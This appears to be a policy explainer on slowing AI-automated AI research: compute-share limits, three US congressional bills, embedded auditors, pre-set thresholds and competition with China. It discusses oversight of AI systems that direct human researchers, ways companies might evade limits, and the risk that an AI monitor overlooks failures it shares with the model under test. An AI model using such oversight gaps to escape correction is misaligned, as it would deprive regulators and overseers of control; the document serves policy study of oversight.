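Computing power is easier to measure. Lifland and colleagues would require AI companies to use at least, say, 70% of it to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for training new models and secret research. Auditors with access to the company's systems would check the shares. They would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would have little reason to publish valuable capability research where rivals could read it. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose such limits with little setup time, although preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

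A limit on experiment compute would slow progress even if an AI system had made researchers more productive. In Greenblatt's formula, with software accounting for half of progress, doubling research labour shortens a six-month interval to 4.9 months. If a regulator also halved experiment compute, the interval would be 5.8 months, so the limit would cancel most of the gain. If labour were a poor substitute for computing power (an elasticity of 0.5), the interval would rise to about 6.5 months. In Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic, extra chips account for over a third of the recent acceleration, which is another reason to think such a limit would affect companies.

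A limit on AI's role in directing staff would be much harder to enforce. A company could call every instruction a suggestion and have a manager approve them all without reading them. Auditors would need to read many messages and guess how free each researcher had felt to ignore them. Lifland and colleagues see a related problem with their most ambitious option, a cap on each company's total risk, because auditors would have to identify the conversations in which AI was automating research. Experiments are easier to audit because they use chips and electricity, and the company's own scheduling software records them.

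A compute limit would probably constrain companies where a limit on AI systems directing human work would not. A company might still evade it by disguising experiments as customer traffic or running them in a country without the rule. The company would also have more reason to use an AI manager that chose experiments well, because each experiment would use a larger share of its compute allowance. The limit might therefore slow AI progress while encouraging companies to let AI systems direct work.

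### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

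| Proposal | Main requirements | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Binding safety standards, tests before internal use or release, and liability for unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

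*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the audits and transparency reports in the original FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. It might therefore add little to the time the government already takes before a release. Approval before release also gives the government no time to review a model before the company's own researchers start using it.

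The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, and it is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of research. Under it, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which would presumably include computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Whether the requirement would also restrict AI systems directing human researchers depends on how "meaningful" is defined. A company whose researchers all took their tasks from an AI system could say that people were involved at every step. CAISI could close that gap by requiring that a person who understands the whole project choose its experiments.

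Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately after passage, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, that would be December 2028. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nothing is done to slow progress. Many people expect it much later, but on Jurkovic's forecast most of the law would come too late. Until the evaluators started work, the Secretary would also have little independent evidence for an emergency order. Congress could reduce this problem by starting the reporting duties and placing the evaluators before the other measures begin.

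Passage could also take a long time. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and when its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, they were still asking experts for advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jurkovic thinks Congress would probably need a major incident to act within 6 to 12 months, and advises campaigners to concentrate on AI companies and California instead.

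AI companies will also try to influence the result. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more, including government power to block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes Amodei's position that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

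All three proposals rely on somebody to judge whether a model is too dangerous. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises rules that stop a company only when auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so approval would depend on disputed judgements under heavy commercial pressure. Auditors might also reject a model too late. Lifland agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable but would rather the government made them than the companies. The speed limit in the SAFE AI Act would partly meet Westover's objection, because it could slow companies before anybody had to decide that a particular model was dangerous.

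### Finding out sooner

Nobody appears to have measured how much time faster oversight has saved, but the Anthropic case and the earlier example of a 34-month lawmaking process allow rough estimates.

| Change | Possible saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators already work inside the company | 28 days | METR's wait for access to Anthropic |
| The company must publish its estimate of the acceleration | 83 days | Time from Anthropic's August report to METR's review |
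| AI tools halve the time for evaluation | 1.5 months | Three-month evaluation in the lawmaking example |
| A rule is in force before the problem arises | 24 months | Time to agree on a rule and bring it into force in the same example |

Embedded auditors work inside a company for long periods with access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators on these terms. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Schiff wants a law requiring independent monitors at every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

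An auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that hired it and can replace it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and called for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Using government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would address much of this concern. The law would also have to specify who could redact their findings. A regulator could read the confidential evidence and publish its own conclusions without revealing the details to rivals.

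GovAI also proposes requiring companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. If Anthropic had been required to publish its private estimate of the acceleration in August, people would have known 83 days before METR's review how close the company was to its threshold.

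The report on research decisions is the most relevant to AI direction. To be useful, it would need to include how many projects an AI system had started, assigned or cancelled in the previous three months, and how often staff had overruled it. A company could understate these figures by labelling the system's decisions as advice, but an embedded auditor could compare a sample of decisions with the project records and question the staff involved. This check would be too unreliable to enforce a limit on AI direction, but it might be good enough to show that AI direction was spreading.

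### Rules and tools prepared in advance

A government saves the most time by agreeing on its response in advance. IFP, a think tank, proposes that the government specify which automated research activities would pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff to safer research or to wider use of existing AI. GovAI similarly recommends emergency plans for large AI-driven cyberattacks, labour market disruption and loss of control over an AI system. In the 34-month example, a rule already in force would cut the total to 10 months.

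Officials would have to be able to measure the threshold. Toner and colleagues found that experts can read the same evidence of automation in opposite ways, and Anthropic's own threshold led to an argument over whether 1.97 was close enough to two. A government could reduce such arguments by naming in advance who makes the estimate, and by starting mild restrictions at 1.5 times the old pace and stricter ones at twice the old pace, so that a small error would matter less.

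AI tools could help evaluators read company records, write new tests and analyse the results. GovAI wants governments, courts, legislatures and civil society to have the means to detect, document and contest harmful uses of AI, and these would probably include AI tools. If half of METR's 78 days at Anthropic went on reading and analysis, and tools made that half five times as fast, the work would take about 47 days. But METR already used Anthropic's models for data analysis, so the 78 days may already reflect some of this gain. Faster evaluation would also not make legislators agree sooner, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow.

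An AI system could also direct the evaluators, for example by choosing which 200 of 50,000 records of agents' work they should read. This could make good use of scarce human attention, as the image classifier did by passing its uncertain cases to people. But the system might overlook the failures it shares with the model under test. Evaluators could guard against this by using a system from a different developer and also reading a random sample of records.

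### Rivals and delayed benefits

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would not do the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because even within the United States Elon Musk would never agree to one. This is a good reason to doubt voluntary measures. A law covering every US company would bind Musk's companies, but it would not bind companies in China.

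Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a 126-day delay, which would fit within that lead. A delay of one or two years would not, unless China slowed down too. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

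Lifland thinks much longer delays would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would like to postpone superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Proposals on this scale would give governments time to write ordinary laws but require cooperation that does not yet exist.

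Slowing AI also delays its benefits, including new medicines. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that the loss could be lasting, because progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart once a pause had driven investors away. This worry applies much more to a complete halt than to a wait of a few weeks. Proposals that move resources towards using existing AI would also partly address it. If companies had to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers, hospitals and businesses could keep benefiting from current models, and the companies would still have revenue. However, investors who had paid for chips in the hope of much more capable models might still decide to stop.
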